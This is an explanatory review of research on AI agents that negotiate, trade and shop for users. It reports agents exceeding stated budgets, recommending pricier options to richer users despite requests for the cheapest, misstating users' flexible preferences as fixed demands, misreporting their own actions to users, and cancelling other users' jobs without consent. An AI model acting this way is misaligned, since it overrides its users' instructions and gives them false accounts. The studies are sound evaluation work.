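Little more than a third of the swaps would benefit both users, and about one in seven would leave both worse off, even though the agents' own records would show every swap as benefiting both. The agents could improve the odds by trading only for books they thought their users would like much more, but they would then make fewer trades.

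Better bargaining can't fix this, because a more skilled agent would only be more likely to get Omar's copy of the detective novel for Lena, who may not want it. Asking her one more question about what she has enjoyed recently might help her more than any improvement in tactics.

### Replaying the trades

The researchers then replayed every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Using the same users and books in each replay reduced the role of luck, which was a serious problem in Project Deal. They found that the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

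Colliander compares agents told to be ruthless with agents told to look after their users but also to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku to Opus improved results by about 0.12, six times as much.

Some of that improvement could come from better understanding instead of better negotiating, since a stronger model may infer more about a reader from the same five-minute chat. If so, the weaker agent both aims for a worse book for its user and is less likely to get it.

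### Was it right to give up the better book?

Some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that every agent could get one, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* article. This is an unusually clear case of an agent putting someone else's interests ahead of its user's.

This example uses invented scores for how much three readers gain from the market. Ruth's agent is ruthless, Carl's is cooperative, and Dina's has found no one who wants her book.

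| | Ruth's gain | Carl's gain | Dina's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl's agent keeps the better book | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
| Carl's agent accepts a worse book | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 |

Carl's concession raises the total gains and spreads them more evenly. By the usual measure of outcome fairness, it is an improvement. But only Carl gives anything up. Ruth, who has the most, loses nothing because her agent had instructions not to concede. If the researchers decided which agents would be cooperative, they also decided which employees would give something up to make the market fair.

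The concession was faithful to Carl if he would rather take a book he wanted less than see a colleague leave with nothing, which the agent may not have known. Plenty of people would, and Carl had joined an event whose stated aim was for everyone to take home a good book. Mark, who didn't want to seem like a haggler, would surely have approved of the concession, but someone who had come for one particular novel might not have. An agent that conceded for either of them would have been following the cooperative instruction, but the instruction would have matched only what Mark wanted.

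There is a further difficulty, which is that the agents were often wrong about which book was worse. On an average pair, the user would actually prefer the "worse" book 39% of the time. Carl might therefore be better off after a sacrifice, and Dina might receive a book she doesn't like. A concession based on two bad guesses could be neither fair nor faithful, however generous it looked in the agents' messages. (凤凰网 describes the employees as giving their rankings to their agents before the trading, but if the agents had seen the rankings, they should have matched far more than 61% of pairs.)

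The concession was probably fair in its overall result, and the low average loss of 0.02 suggests that cooperative agents didn't sacrifice much. But it wasn't reliably faithful, because faithfulness requires some reason to think that the particular user would agree. Anthropic could have checked by asking users in the chat whether they would take a book they liked less if it meant that everyone got a book. Their answers would also have let the researchers compare the agents' generosity with the users' own.

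### Why instructions mattered more in Chicago

In the Camry market, the identity of the person who wrote an agent's instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation in how agents divided the surplus. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining were not clearly more likely to sell their items, and buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. Anthropic acknowledges that this is in some tension with the Chicago results.

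Part of the explanation is that Project Deal couldn't measure the effect of instructions precisely. It estimated that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, but the true effect could be anything from paying about $4.50 more to paying about $3.30 less. A saving of $3.30 would be larger than the $2.45 that buyers gained from having Opus. The plausible effects on the chance of selling an item range from a decrease of about 8 percentage points to an increase of about 18. In Chicago, by contrast, each agent bargained with hundreds of others, which makes much smaller differences detectable.

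The experiments also measured different things. The Chicago figure covers every difference between people's instructions, including opening offers, concessions, walk-away rules and clarity. Project Deal sorted people into aggressive and non-aggressive groups after Claude had read their interviews. Two users in the aggressive group might have given very different advice. One, Brian, told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another might have asked for a high opening price and a quick compromise. If some aggressive advice helps and some hurts, the average effect can be close to zero even though the wording matters a great deal. The same applies to the two sets of instructions in Project Swap.

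Claude's interviews may also have narrowed the differences between users. In the Chicago study, people wrote the strategy themselves, so the quality of an agent's instructions depended on its user's skill at writing them. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed users and their answers informed a custom set of instructions, so a user who gave vague answers could still end up with a competent agent. Interviews could therefore help people who lack what the Chicago researchers call machine fluency, but neither of Anthropic's experiments compared an interview with instructions that users wrote alone.

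The markets also differed in how much a tough negotiator could gain. In the Camry negotiation, the buyer and seller had $4,000 to divide and could deal only with each other. In Project Deal, an agent that demanded too much for a lamp could lose the buyer to another seller, and such competition tends to limit what any bargaining style can achieve.

What people told their agents did matter in one respect in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers' goods went for about $6 more, almost entirely because those sellers had stated asking prices about $26 higher on average. Anthropic reasonably adjusts for this to isolate the effect of bargaining style. But users also tell their agents the asking price, and it may have been the most useful thing they said. It is hard to be sure, since people who ask for more may simply own better things.

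Project Swap was replayed many times, so it provides stronger evidence than Project Deal that the model can matter more than the instructions. But Anthropic's researchers tried only some instructions, and the result doesn't rule out that others could make a large difference.

### No market run by people

Neither project had a human baseline, so it is unclear whether the agents made outcomes more or less equal than they would have been between people. If the bike's owner would have sold it for $30 in person, even the Haiku agent got her a better price, and unequal agents would be replacing a larger inequality between good and bad hagglers. If people would have split the difference most of the time, as many did in Chicago, the agents introduced a new inequality.

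Project Swap could easily have run a market where people traded books in person, since that needs no software. Employees could also have taken turns, in random order, picking their favourite books from a table, which would have shown how much haggling adds over a simple rule.

All the participants worked for a company that develops AI agents, and they volunteered. They are probably better than most people at telling a language model what they want, and more forgiving when it gets something wrong. They traded with colleagues, using $100 the company had given them. A stranger selling a car has more reason to mislead a buyer than a coworker selling ping-pong balls. Anthropic says it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial, and it expects agents that deal with companies to face very different incentives.

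All the agents ran on Anthropic's own models. Anthropic sells both Opus and Haiku, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that the stronger model, Opus, is worth paying for. However, it published the finding that users couldn't see much difference, which goes against that interest. An agent from another developer might concede more or less than either model, and mixing developers could produce misunderstandings that never arise between Claude models.

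### Asking lawyers how to negotiate

When Anthropic published Project Deal, it wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to Colliander and 凤凰网, who summarized the report, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome for both sides. Anthropic declined to comment, so the only sources for these plans are unnamed.

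The user could sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. In Project Swap, such a document could have settled whether Carl's agent was allowed to give up a better book for Dina's sake. The user could also point to it if the agent broke a rule. But it can't help with preferences that neither side thought to write down. For example, the man with two snowboards would probably have signed a document authorizing his agent to buy him a snowboard.

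The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. The agents in Project Deal never did, and a single message before the snowboard purchase would have prevented the mistake. Asking before each of five or six deals wouldn't have been a burden, but asking before every offer would defeat the purpose of delegating. Another question is how suspicious an agent should be of other agents to avoid being easily cheated without becoming "paranoid", as one source put it, and turning down good deals.

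The Project Swap study suggests that agents may need a certificate similar to the licenses that American stockbrokers and financial advisers get by passing exams, together with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The study also uses as a model the stockbrokers' duty to seek the best available price for their clients.

The ten-book ranking would be too short for that test. An agent that ranked the books at random would match its user on at least 28 of the 45 pairs (62%) about one time in five. Averaged over 201 people, 61% is clearly better than guessing, but the same score for one person's agent is almost no evidence of whether that agent knows its user. A useful test would need many more comparisons, which would take up more of the time the user hoped to save.

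Certification also wouldn't make agents equal. Haiku and Opus might both pass a licensing exam, but the Haiku user would still pay more for the same lamp. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the competition with 180,000 negotiations, told the *Financial Times* that capable models could help people who have never been able to afford a negotiator, but that differences in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

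## Simulated purchases: agents that overspend, concede or act on a user's wealth

The agents in Anthropic's book market mostly lacked information about their users, but in simulated purchases, agents have failed users who gave clear instructions. One paid $900 for a phone when the user's budget was $500, and another recommended business class to someone who had asked for the most affordable fare.

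An agent misunderstands its user when it is wrong about what the user wants, like the Project Deal agent that bought a man a second snowboard. It misrepresents the user when it has correct information about what they want but acts against it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a model can lose track of a limit during a long conversation. Asking more questions can clear up a misunderstanding, but it won't help when the user has already said "no more than $500" and the agent spends more.

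### Paying more than the user has

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over electronics, vehicles and homes. Every model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Each buyer-seller pairing negotiated over 50 products at five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each.

Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest possible price, reject anything over budget and not reveal the budget unless necessary. One product in the dataset is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596:

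| Budget rule | Budget for the Camry | What a faithful buyer agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of retail | $32,394 | Bargain, and never pay above retail |
| Retail | $26,995 | Bargain |
| Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,296 | Bargain hard, or walk away |
| Wholesale | $21,596 | Walk away unless the seller gives up all profit |
| 80% of wholesale | $17,277 | Walk away |

The buyer agents exceeded their budgets in 0.36% of negotiations with GPT-4o-mini, 2.73% with o3, 6.25% with GPT-3.5 and 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. These averages understate the risk to users with lower budgets, because no agent exceeded either of the two highest budgets. If all the breaches came from the other three, the rates there were five thirds as high, or about 4.6% for o3 and 19.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

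Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a phone purchase in which the user had $500 for an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent negotiated a 10% discount and accepted, which put the user about $400 over budget. The agent misrepresented the user, since its instructions included the limit. A payment system that refused any charge above $500 would have prevented the purchase.

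Such a block wouldn't prevent every failure. Some buyer agents with the highest budget paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked how much they could spend. The buyer gave the figure, the seller based its next offer on it, and the buyer accepted. For the Camry, a price of $30,000 would be within the budget but $3,005 above the retail price. Liu's benchmark had to program the other side to exploit a leaked limit, but the sellers here did it unprompted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 didn't overpay like this.

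Agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. Average discounts varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budgets. On the Camry, 9% of the retail price is about $2,430. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with less than the retail price needs a discount to stay within budget. But the instructions always asked for the lowest price, so an agent shouldn't stop bargaining just because its user has money left.

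Other negotiations never reached a decision. Weak buyer models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out. The user lost no money on the product but still paid to run the long conversation.

### What a weaker agent costs

Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured how unequal negotiating ability affects price, using 39 cases in which every pairing of models they compared had reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both sides, the average discount was 6.11%. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average payment by about 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller with a weaker model lowered it by about 7% to 14%.

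The 2% figure for buyers is an average in dollars, and expensive property must dominate it because the average payment was about $1.4 million. The loss is larger when every product counts equally. As buyers, GPT-3.5 got a 2.99% discount and DeepSeek-R1 got 6.11%, so GPT-3.5 paid about 3.3% more for a typical product (0.9701 ÷ 0.9389).

The loss for sellers is much larger than it looks. Stanford HAI describes it as up to 14% of profit, but the figure measures what the buyer paid, and the seller still has to cover the wholesale cost. Applied to the Camry, the average discounts give:

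| Seller's agent | Discount | Price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $25,346 | $3,750 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $22,311 | $715 |

A seller with the weaker agent would lose about 81% of the profit. A small business that sells through a cheap agent could therefore be at greater risk than a customer who buys through a strong one.

All nine models are now old, and the strongest negotiators among them already misbehaved less. The measurements also relied on GPT-4o to identify the seller's offered price in each conversation and whether the buyer had accepted. Some apparent breaches could be misreadings, for instance if GPT-4o recorded an acceptance when the buyer was only discussing a price.

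### Conceding too quickly

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, avoided this problem by letting agents discuss any price but treating only offers submitted through a special command as formal offers that could become deals. The researchers, most of them at Yale, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each of the 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 products for up to ten rounds. For 400 products, the buyer's maximum price was at least as high as the seller's minimum. For the other 200, no deal could satisfy both.

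When a good deal was possible, every model broke its own limit less than 1% of the time. When none was possible, the rate depended heavily on the opponent. GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 2.3% of these cases on average, but in 11.5% (23 of 200 products) when the buyer was o3. An agent that keeps to its limit against a mild opponent may still give way to a forceful one, so testing it only against mild opponents would overstate its safety.

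Agents that stayed within the limit could still bargain badly. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up an average of 67% of its remaining surplus each time it raised its offer, compared with 47% for o3. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and first offers $60 to a seller who needs at least $50. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate, the next two offers would be $86.80 (60 + 0.67 × 40) and about $96. At o3's rate, they would be $78.80 and about $89. If the seller accepts the third offer, the buyer gains about $4 at Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate and about $11 at o3's.

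The fast concessions didn't lead to more agreements. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 86% of possible deals and got 24% of the surplus in them, while o3 closed 98% and got 47%. Friendly agents did close more deals in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, but an agent can be friendly without giving way on price.

Giving both sides the same model didn't guarantee an even split. When o3 played both sides, the seller got 67.7% of the surplus, but when DeepSeek-V3 did, the split was almost even. The seller always named the first price, and o3 typically opened at about three times its minimum price. If everyone used the same aggressive model, people would still do better selling than buying, at least in markets where the seller goes first.

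### The same request from a richer and a poorer user

A purchase can go wrong before any bargaining starts, when the agent decides which options to show. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Et Tu, Brute?*, using about 325,000 runs with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. The agents chose from 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 computer science doctoral programmes. Prices were the same for everyone, so only the agent's selection could change what a user paid.

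The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these five attributes had two levels, and the users covered every combination (2⁵ = 32). An agent could look up these details or read Alex's email before it recommended five options. The researchers averaged the five prices, then subtracted the average for the 16 poorer users from the average for the 16 richer ones.

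In one run, Alex asked for the most affordable flight to Chicago. Without any personal information, the agent recommended a $91 economy ticket. With access to Alex's data, it found three emails about money and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still available.

Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer users in every domain with usable data. These are the average gaps for three of the models tested:

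| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of these runs, but what it found barely affected its choice of flights.

Most of the gap came from agents steering richer users towards expensive options. Compared with the recommendations of an agent that knew nothing about its user, the average recommended flight cost $85 more for richer users and $51 less for poorer ones. Recommended insurance cost $172 a month more for richer users, while the $14 fall for poorer ones could easily be due to chance.

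### How an inbox reveals wealth

Alex's inbox held ten emails, two for each attribute. The subject lines were the same for rich and poor users, and only the text differed. For example, the email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" listed capital gains of $847,000 for a richer Alex and wages of $31,400 for a poorer one. Neither figure is relevant to choosing a conveniently timed flight from Denver to Chicago.

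No model showed a significant gap when the agents saw only the subject lines, so the agents must have inferred wealth from the body of the emails. When they could read the whole inbox, the gap for flights was about a third as large as when they could look up the user's finances directly.

Limiting an agent's access to emails could widen the gap. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two emails, its gap for flights was $248, compared with $59 when it could read all ten. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were $175 and $91. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two emails about money in 97% of runs, so no other emails weakened the impression that the user was rich or poor. A user who limits an agent to a few emails for privacy may not realise that the agent will pick the most revealing ones.

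Blocking one type of information had a similar effect, as the monthly insurance gaps show:

| Model | Nothing blocked | Job blocked | Finances blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $122 | $171 | −$14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $217 | $246 | −$3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $284 | $317 | −$9 |

Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents give more weight to the financial details once the job is hidden. This is plausible because they gave half of the rich simulated users hourly or entry-level jobs and made half of the poor ones executives or senior professionals. An agent given large capital gains and a shift schedule has mixed evidence about the user's wealth. If the schedule is hidden, the user looks rich. Hiding the job didn't always widen the gap, though. For GPT-5-mini, it reduced the insurance gap from $124 to $105.

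The apparent success of blocking financial information in the last column follows almost automatically from the study's design. The researchers combined the attributes evenly, so a user's job and neighbourhood gave no clue to whether that user was in the rich or the poor group. Once the finances were hidden, an agent had no way to treat the two groups differently. In reality, executives are usually richer than shift workers, so an agent could still guess a user's wealth from the remaining details.

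### Perhaps richer users want the better seat

Richer people tend to spend more on comfort. If someone with $847,000 in capital gains says only "Find me a flight", she may well want a direct flight in a wide seat, and a human assistant might book the same. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this. They measured prices, not satisfaction, and had no real users to ask, so a price gap after a neutral request doesn't show that anyone was worse off.

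The argument is weaker for insurance, where the agents steered richer users to plans with lower deductibles. A deductible is the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to pay, and a rich patient can more easily afford a large one. The argument also relies on averages, which don't describe a rich woman who hates spending money on flights. If her agent guesses wrong after a neutral request, it has misjudged her preferences.

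The argument depends on filling in a preference that the user hasn't stated, so it fails when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to richer users and $128 to poorer ones. It had a clear instruction and didn't follow it for the richer users, which is misrepresentation. The agents rarely mentioned the trade-off, so a user who trusted the recommendation usually wouldn't have known that a cheaper flight existed.

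Poorer users dislike extra stops too, yet the agent gave them the cheap flights. So even if nobody wants literally the cheapest flight when it takes two stops to save $10, that doesn't explain why the agent treated wealthier users differently. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can comfortably afford. That would technically make the failure a misunderstanding, though "cheapest" hardly needs interpreting.

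Not every model failed this way. For the same request, the gap was only $21 with GPT-5 and $20 with Claude Opus 4.8, so the explicit instruction removed most of Claude's usual gap. The average of five prices can't show whether the cheapest flight was on the list, because the $91 ticket and four others averaging about $397 would also average $336. A user who reads the whole list could still find the bargain, but an agent with permission to buy might never mention it.

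Users can protect themselves by stating a price limit. A request for a flight "under $200" nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But users need some idea of prices to set a useful limit, and one that is too generous may lead to the overpayment that Zhu, Sun and colleagues found.

### What changes when the user is there

In all these experiments, the agent got its instructions and then worked alone. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with agents whose users stayed in contact. The study covered 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, such as the sale of a bicycle and the division of camping supplies.

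Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. The agent consulted this user before the negotiation, could ask questions during it and needed the user's consent for the final deal. Only one side had a user present, and the agents on both sides ran on the same model. The researchers also tried a user who gave only an initial briefing and one who gave only unhelpful replies such as "I'll leave it to you."

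| User | Change in payout | Agents that misled or wrongly pressured their user | Agents that misled or wrongly pressured the other side, or offered terms outside the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Agents with an active user opened with more aggressive offers on average and conceded in smaller steps. They earned higher payouts in games about a single price or sum of money, but showed no clear gain in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods. A user who has time to supervise an agent could therefore gain at the expense of one who doesn't.

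The agents were also less honest about what their users wanted when the user was active. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of negotiations with an active user, compared with 2.92% with no user present. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable." This is a common bargaining tactic, and the researchers don't generally count it as misconduct, but this user had ruled it out.

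In another negotiation, a passive user left the decision to the agent. The agent said it would make a counteroffer, then accepted the existing offer and blamed "the system" for finalising the deal. Asking the user more questions wouldn't have helped, since the agent had misreported its own action. Misconduct persisted when the researchers gave agents the user's private information directly, so a lack of information about the user can't be the main cause.

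The rate at which agents misled or pressured their users ranged from 1.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5. A language model identified these cases and agreed fairly well with a human reader, but that check covered only 20 negotiations, so small differences between models mean little.

### Testing an agent with someone to report to

These results show that tests which give an agent written instructions and then leave it alone miss false reports to users, because there is no user to lie to. Such tests would still have found some misconduct by these agents towards the other side. The agents in Project Deal also worked without their users, so their conduct may not predict that of a product that messages its user during a sale.

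The deals alone wouldn't reveal the problem either, because Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payout. Evaluators therefore have to read the conversations. A passive user is easy to add to a test because it needs only one stock reply, and agents still committed about 60% as much misconduct towards passive users as towards active ones.

Approval of the final deal should be tested separately, because asking for approval gives the agent an occasion to misreport the deal. In a smaller experiment with four of the models, removing the approval step reduced misconduct towards users from 13.4% to 4.3% and hardly changed payouts. Users should still have a veto, since a real user may object to a deal for reasons that payouts don't measure. It might be better for the software to show the user the exact terms instead of relying on the agent's summary.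 Letting the simulated users read the whole negotiation didn't make agents more truthful, but it would give a real user the chance to notice a false report.

To tell whether a failure is a misunderstanding or a misrepresentation, an evaluator could also ask the agent to state the user's goal and limit just before it acts. If the agent answers "the cheapest flight" and then books business class, it identified the goal correctly but didn't act on it. The question might remind the agent of its instructions, so some runs should leave it out.

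### Would a human broker do better?

None of these four studies had a human baseline, and even the users in Pan and colleagues' experiment were simulated. People might not do better, since a broker who earns a commission has a reason to recommend the more expensive plan.

For human bargaining, Bergemann and colleagues point to records of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, where buyers and sellers exchange offers much as the agents in their experiment did. More patient buyers paid less, and experienced traders got more of the surplus. Researchers could use these records to compare how quickly people and agents concede on similar goods. They couldn't easily compare surplus or how often buyers exceed their limits, because eBay doesn't record the most a buyer would have paid. *PieArena* (2026) comes closer to allowing such comparisons because its cases assign an exact value to each outcome.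 It includes 167 negotiations between people at a business school and more than 25,000 by AI agents.

However, eBay's traders mostly act for themselves, and a fair comparison for a personal agent is a person who acts for someone else. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with human representatives, going back to 1974, that suggest the involvement of the people they represent can change how they bargain and how ethically they behave. Similar experiments with the seven games would show whether people also misreport offers when they have to ask for approval.

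To test whether human agents steer clients by wealth, researchers could send matched clients to travel agents and insurance brokers. Half would seem rich and half poor, and all would ask for the cheapest option. The budget test would be even easier to repeat with people. Researchers could hire them to buy a Camry with $17,277 of someone else's money, pay them for following the instructions, and count how many agreed to a price over that budget.

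## Shared resources: one agent for each person or one for the whole group

An agent can follow its user's instructions perfectly and still leave that user worse off if other people's agents use the same resource. In the chip game, where groups seemed to gain from optional delegation, both sides had to accept every trade. But people can start jobs on a shared computer without their colleagues' consent, so each agent can harm users it doesn't represent.

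*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether a group does better with one agent for each person or a single agent for everyone. The single agent got better results on average in all four simulated settings.

### Taking a little more

Suppose four people share a computer that slows down as it gets busier. Each job earns its owner $40, minus $1 for every job running on the computer. If each person runs 5 jobs, the 20 jobs earn $20 each, so each person gets $100. Iris, one of the four, has an agent that considers adding a sixth job for her.

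| Iris's jobs | Jobs for each other person | Iris earns | Each other person earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $100 | $100 |
| 6 | 5 | $114 | $95 |
| 6 | 6 | $96 | $96 |
| 8 | 8 | $64 | $64 |

A sixth job earns Iris $14 more and costs the others $5 each. Their agents have the same reason to add one, and once they all do, everyone earns less than at the start. Each agent could then earn its user more by adding a seventh. The agents stop at 8 jobs each, because one job more or fewer would earn an agent's user $63 instead of $64.

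None of these agents has made a mistake, since each correctly treats more money as its user's goal and chooses the best number of jobs given what the others are doing. Asked to choose between running 7 jobs and 8 while the others ran 8, Iris would choose 8, as her agent did. She would much prefer that everyone ran 5, but her agent controls only her jobs. Everyone also gets the same surplus, so a measure of outcome fairness would not detect that joint surplus has fallen from $400 to $256.

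### Four shared resources

Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that received every user's request with teams of agents that each received only their own user's request. They simulated all the users and tested up to five models per setting: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max.

- **Computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs running overnight on a budget too small for all of them. Every agent could see all the jobs and cancel anyone's, but its user had told it only how much that user's own jobs mattered. Agents could message each other.
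- **Software release.** Four users each wanted a bug fix included in a release, but the shared test machines couldn't check all four before the deadline. Agents communicated through comments that the others could read.
- **Clinic.** Patients who needed urgent appointments called a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent had to move a routine patient and find that person another time. The 17 to 52 agents shared a calendar and patient notes, and could also send messages.
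- **Group booking.** Groups of 4, 8 or 16 users shared a food order, restaurant reservation or trip. One user had a special request, such as paying more than an equal share so that others could pay less. Agents edited the same booking and exchanged private messages.

For the computing budget and the release, the score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would achieve. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without a displaced patient losing out. For group bookings, it is how often the final booking honoured the special request. This last score is closer to measuring fidelity to one user than the welfare of the group.

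| Setting | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group booking | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The separate agents in the table could communicate. Without messages, they scored only 7% and 2% on the computing budget.

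The clinic result may somewhat overstate how well the shared agent performs, because the researchers screened the scenarios during development to ensure a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle them. The clinic's agents also resemble receptionists more than personal agents, since they were told to give urgent appointments to the patients with the greatest medical need.

### Why the separate agents did worse

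In one computing scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but the budget was 100 million. The jobs started automatically and together used about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget would run out after about five hours. Most jobs needed 15 hours, so almost none would finish if every agent left its user's jobs running.

Some agent had to cancel jobs early, but as teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

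This differs from Iris's example because some of the researchers had told their agents that they could wait. One had routine checks to run and said to drop as many as necessary. Another was building a feature and said Friday would be fine. Their agents could have given way and still represented them faithfully, so the failure came more from poor coordination than from divided loyalties.

In the clinic, separate agents can fail because each has only part of the information. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to move next week's blood test. His daughter later calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. When facts were split between calls like this, GPT-5.6-sol's shared agent succeeded with 92.6% of urgent patients, compared with 56.9% for its separate agents. When each patient explained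 everything in one call, the figures were 96.8% and 92.8%. But the gap between Opus 5's shared and separate agents was almost the same in both cases. For 80% of the patients Opus 5's separate agents missed in the split-call scenarios, one of those agents had all the relevant facts by the end.

In the group bookings, agents often acted before reading their messages, which included users' requests. One man with coeliac disease, for example, didn't want his colleagues to spend their $92 dinner budget on a special gluten-free meal for him, because two side dishes would do. In completed bookings, such requests were almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen them before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

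Agents also changed the booking in ways that went against the special request in 65% to 77% of runs. In more than half of the Claude runs, the agents made unsupported claims about a person. Claude Opus 5 identified these claims, including those in its own runs, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human judgments.

### Who got what

There is much less evidence about how the gains were divided. In the computing groups of four, Paliskara and colleagues measured evenness with the Jain index, which is 1 when everyone does equally well and 0.25 when only one of the four gets anything. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. The comparison leaves out runs in which all four users got nothing, which would have been perfectly even.

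An even division may not be a good one. Besides the routine checks and the new feature, the 100-million-token scenario included 40 tests for an executive launch review and 10 experiments for a research paper. The table compares a plan that favours the most urgent work with one that gives each researcher 25 million tokens.

| | Urgent work first | Equal budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Launch tests finished | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
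| Paper experiments finished | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Routine checks finished | 0 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| New feature | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Jain index of the shares finished | 0.45 | 0.74 |

Equal budgets leave the launch review with only a third of its evidence and probably waste a quarter of the tokens on a feature that never gets past its first stage. Although equal budgets look fairer, the researcher who offered to wait until Friday might well prefer the first plan.

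Some agents imposed their own priorities on other users by stopping or cutting back those users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so overruling one member sometimes gave the group a better result.

At least one user got nothing in 13% of the group bookings that Opus 5's separate agents completed and in 28% of those that Sonnet 5's completed.

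### Remedies

Adding a team leader helped most with the computing budget. The leader was an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and each user kept a personal agent. It was told to put tokens where they did the most good rather than aim for equal shares. Every version of the leader improved the score, whether it controlled the jobs or only gave advice.

Adding a leader didn't always help. In the hardest software release, a leader without guidance lowered the score from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Scores averaged 97% across the three release scenarios, with only five runs of each, when the leader and the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the leader dropped the least important fix at the start.

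Giving one agent control of the checkout barely improved group bookings. Having the software block orders until the agent had read its messages worked better. When the researchers reran bookings in which Opus 5 had failed to honour the request, 45.5% succeeded without any changes and 73.1% succeeded with the block.

At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%. But the shared agent didn't get those instructions, and it might have improved too. The computing results have the same problem. Teams of four and eight with a leader beat a shared agent, but the leader was told to rank jobs strictly by value, while the shared agent was told only "Do your best for everyone."

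Agents running on the same model may also need something to make them behave differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on Gemini averaged 5.04 jobs. The average was 5.50 when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number.

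### How people share a resource

*Worse Together* compares two ways of using AI and includes no human groups, so it can't show whether people managing the budget or the calendar themselves would do better than either.

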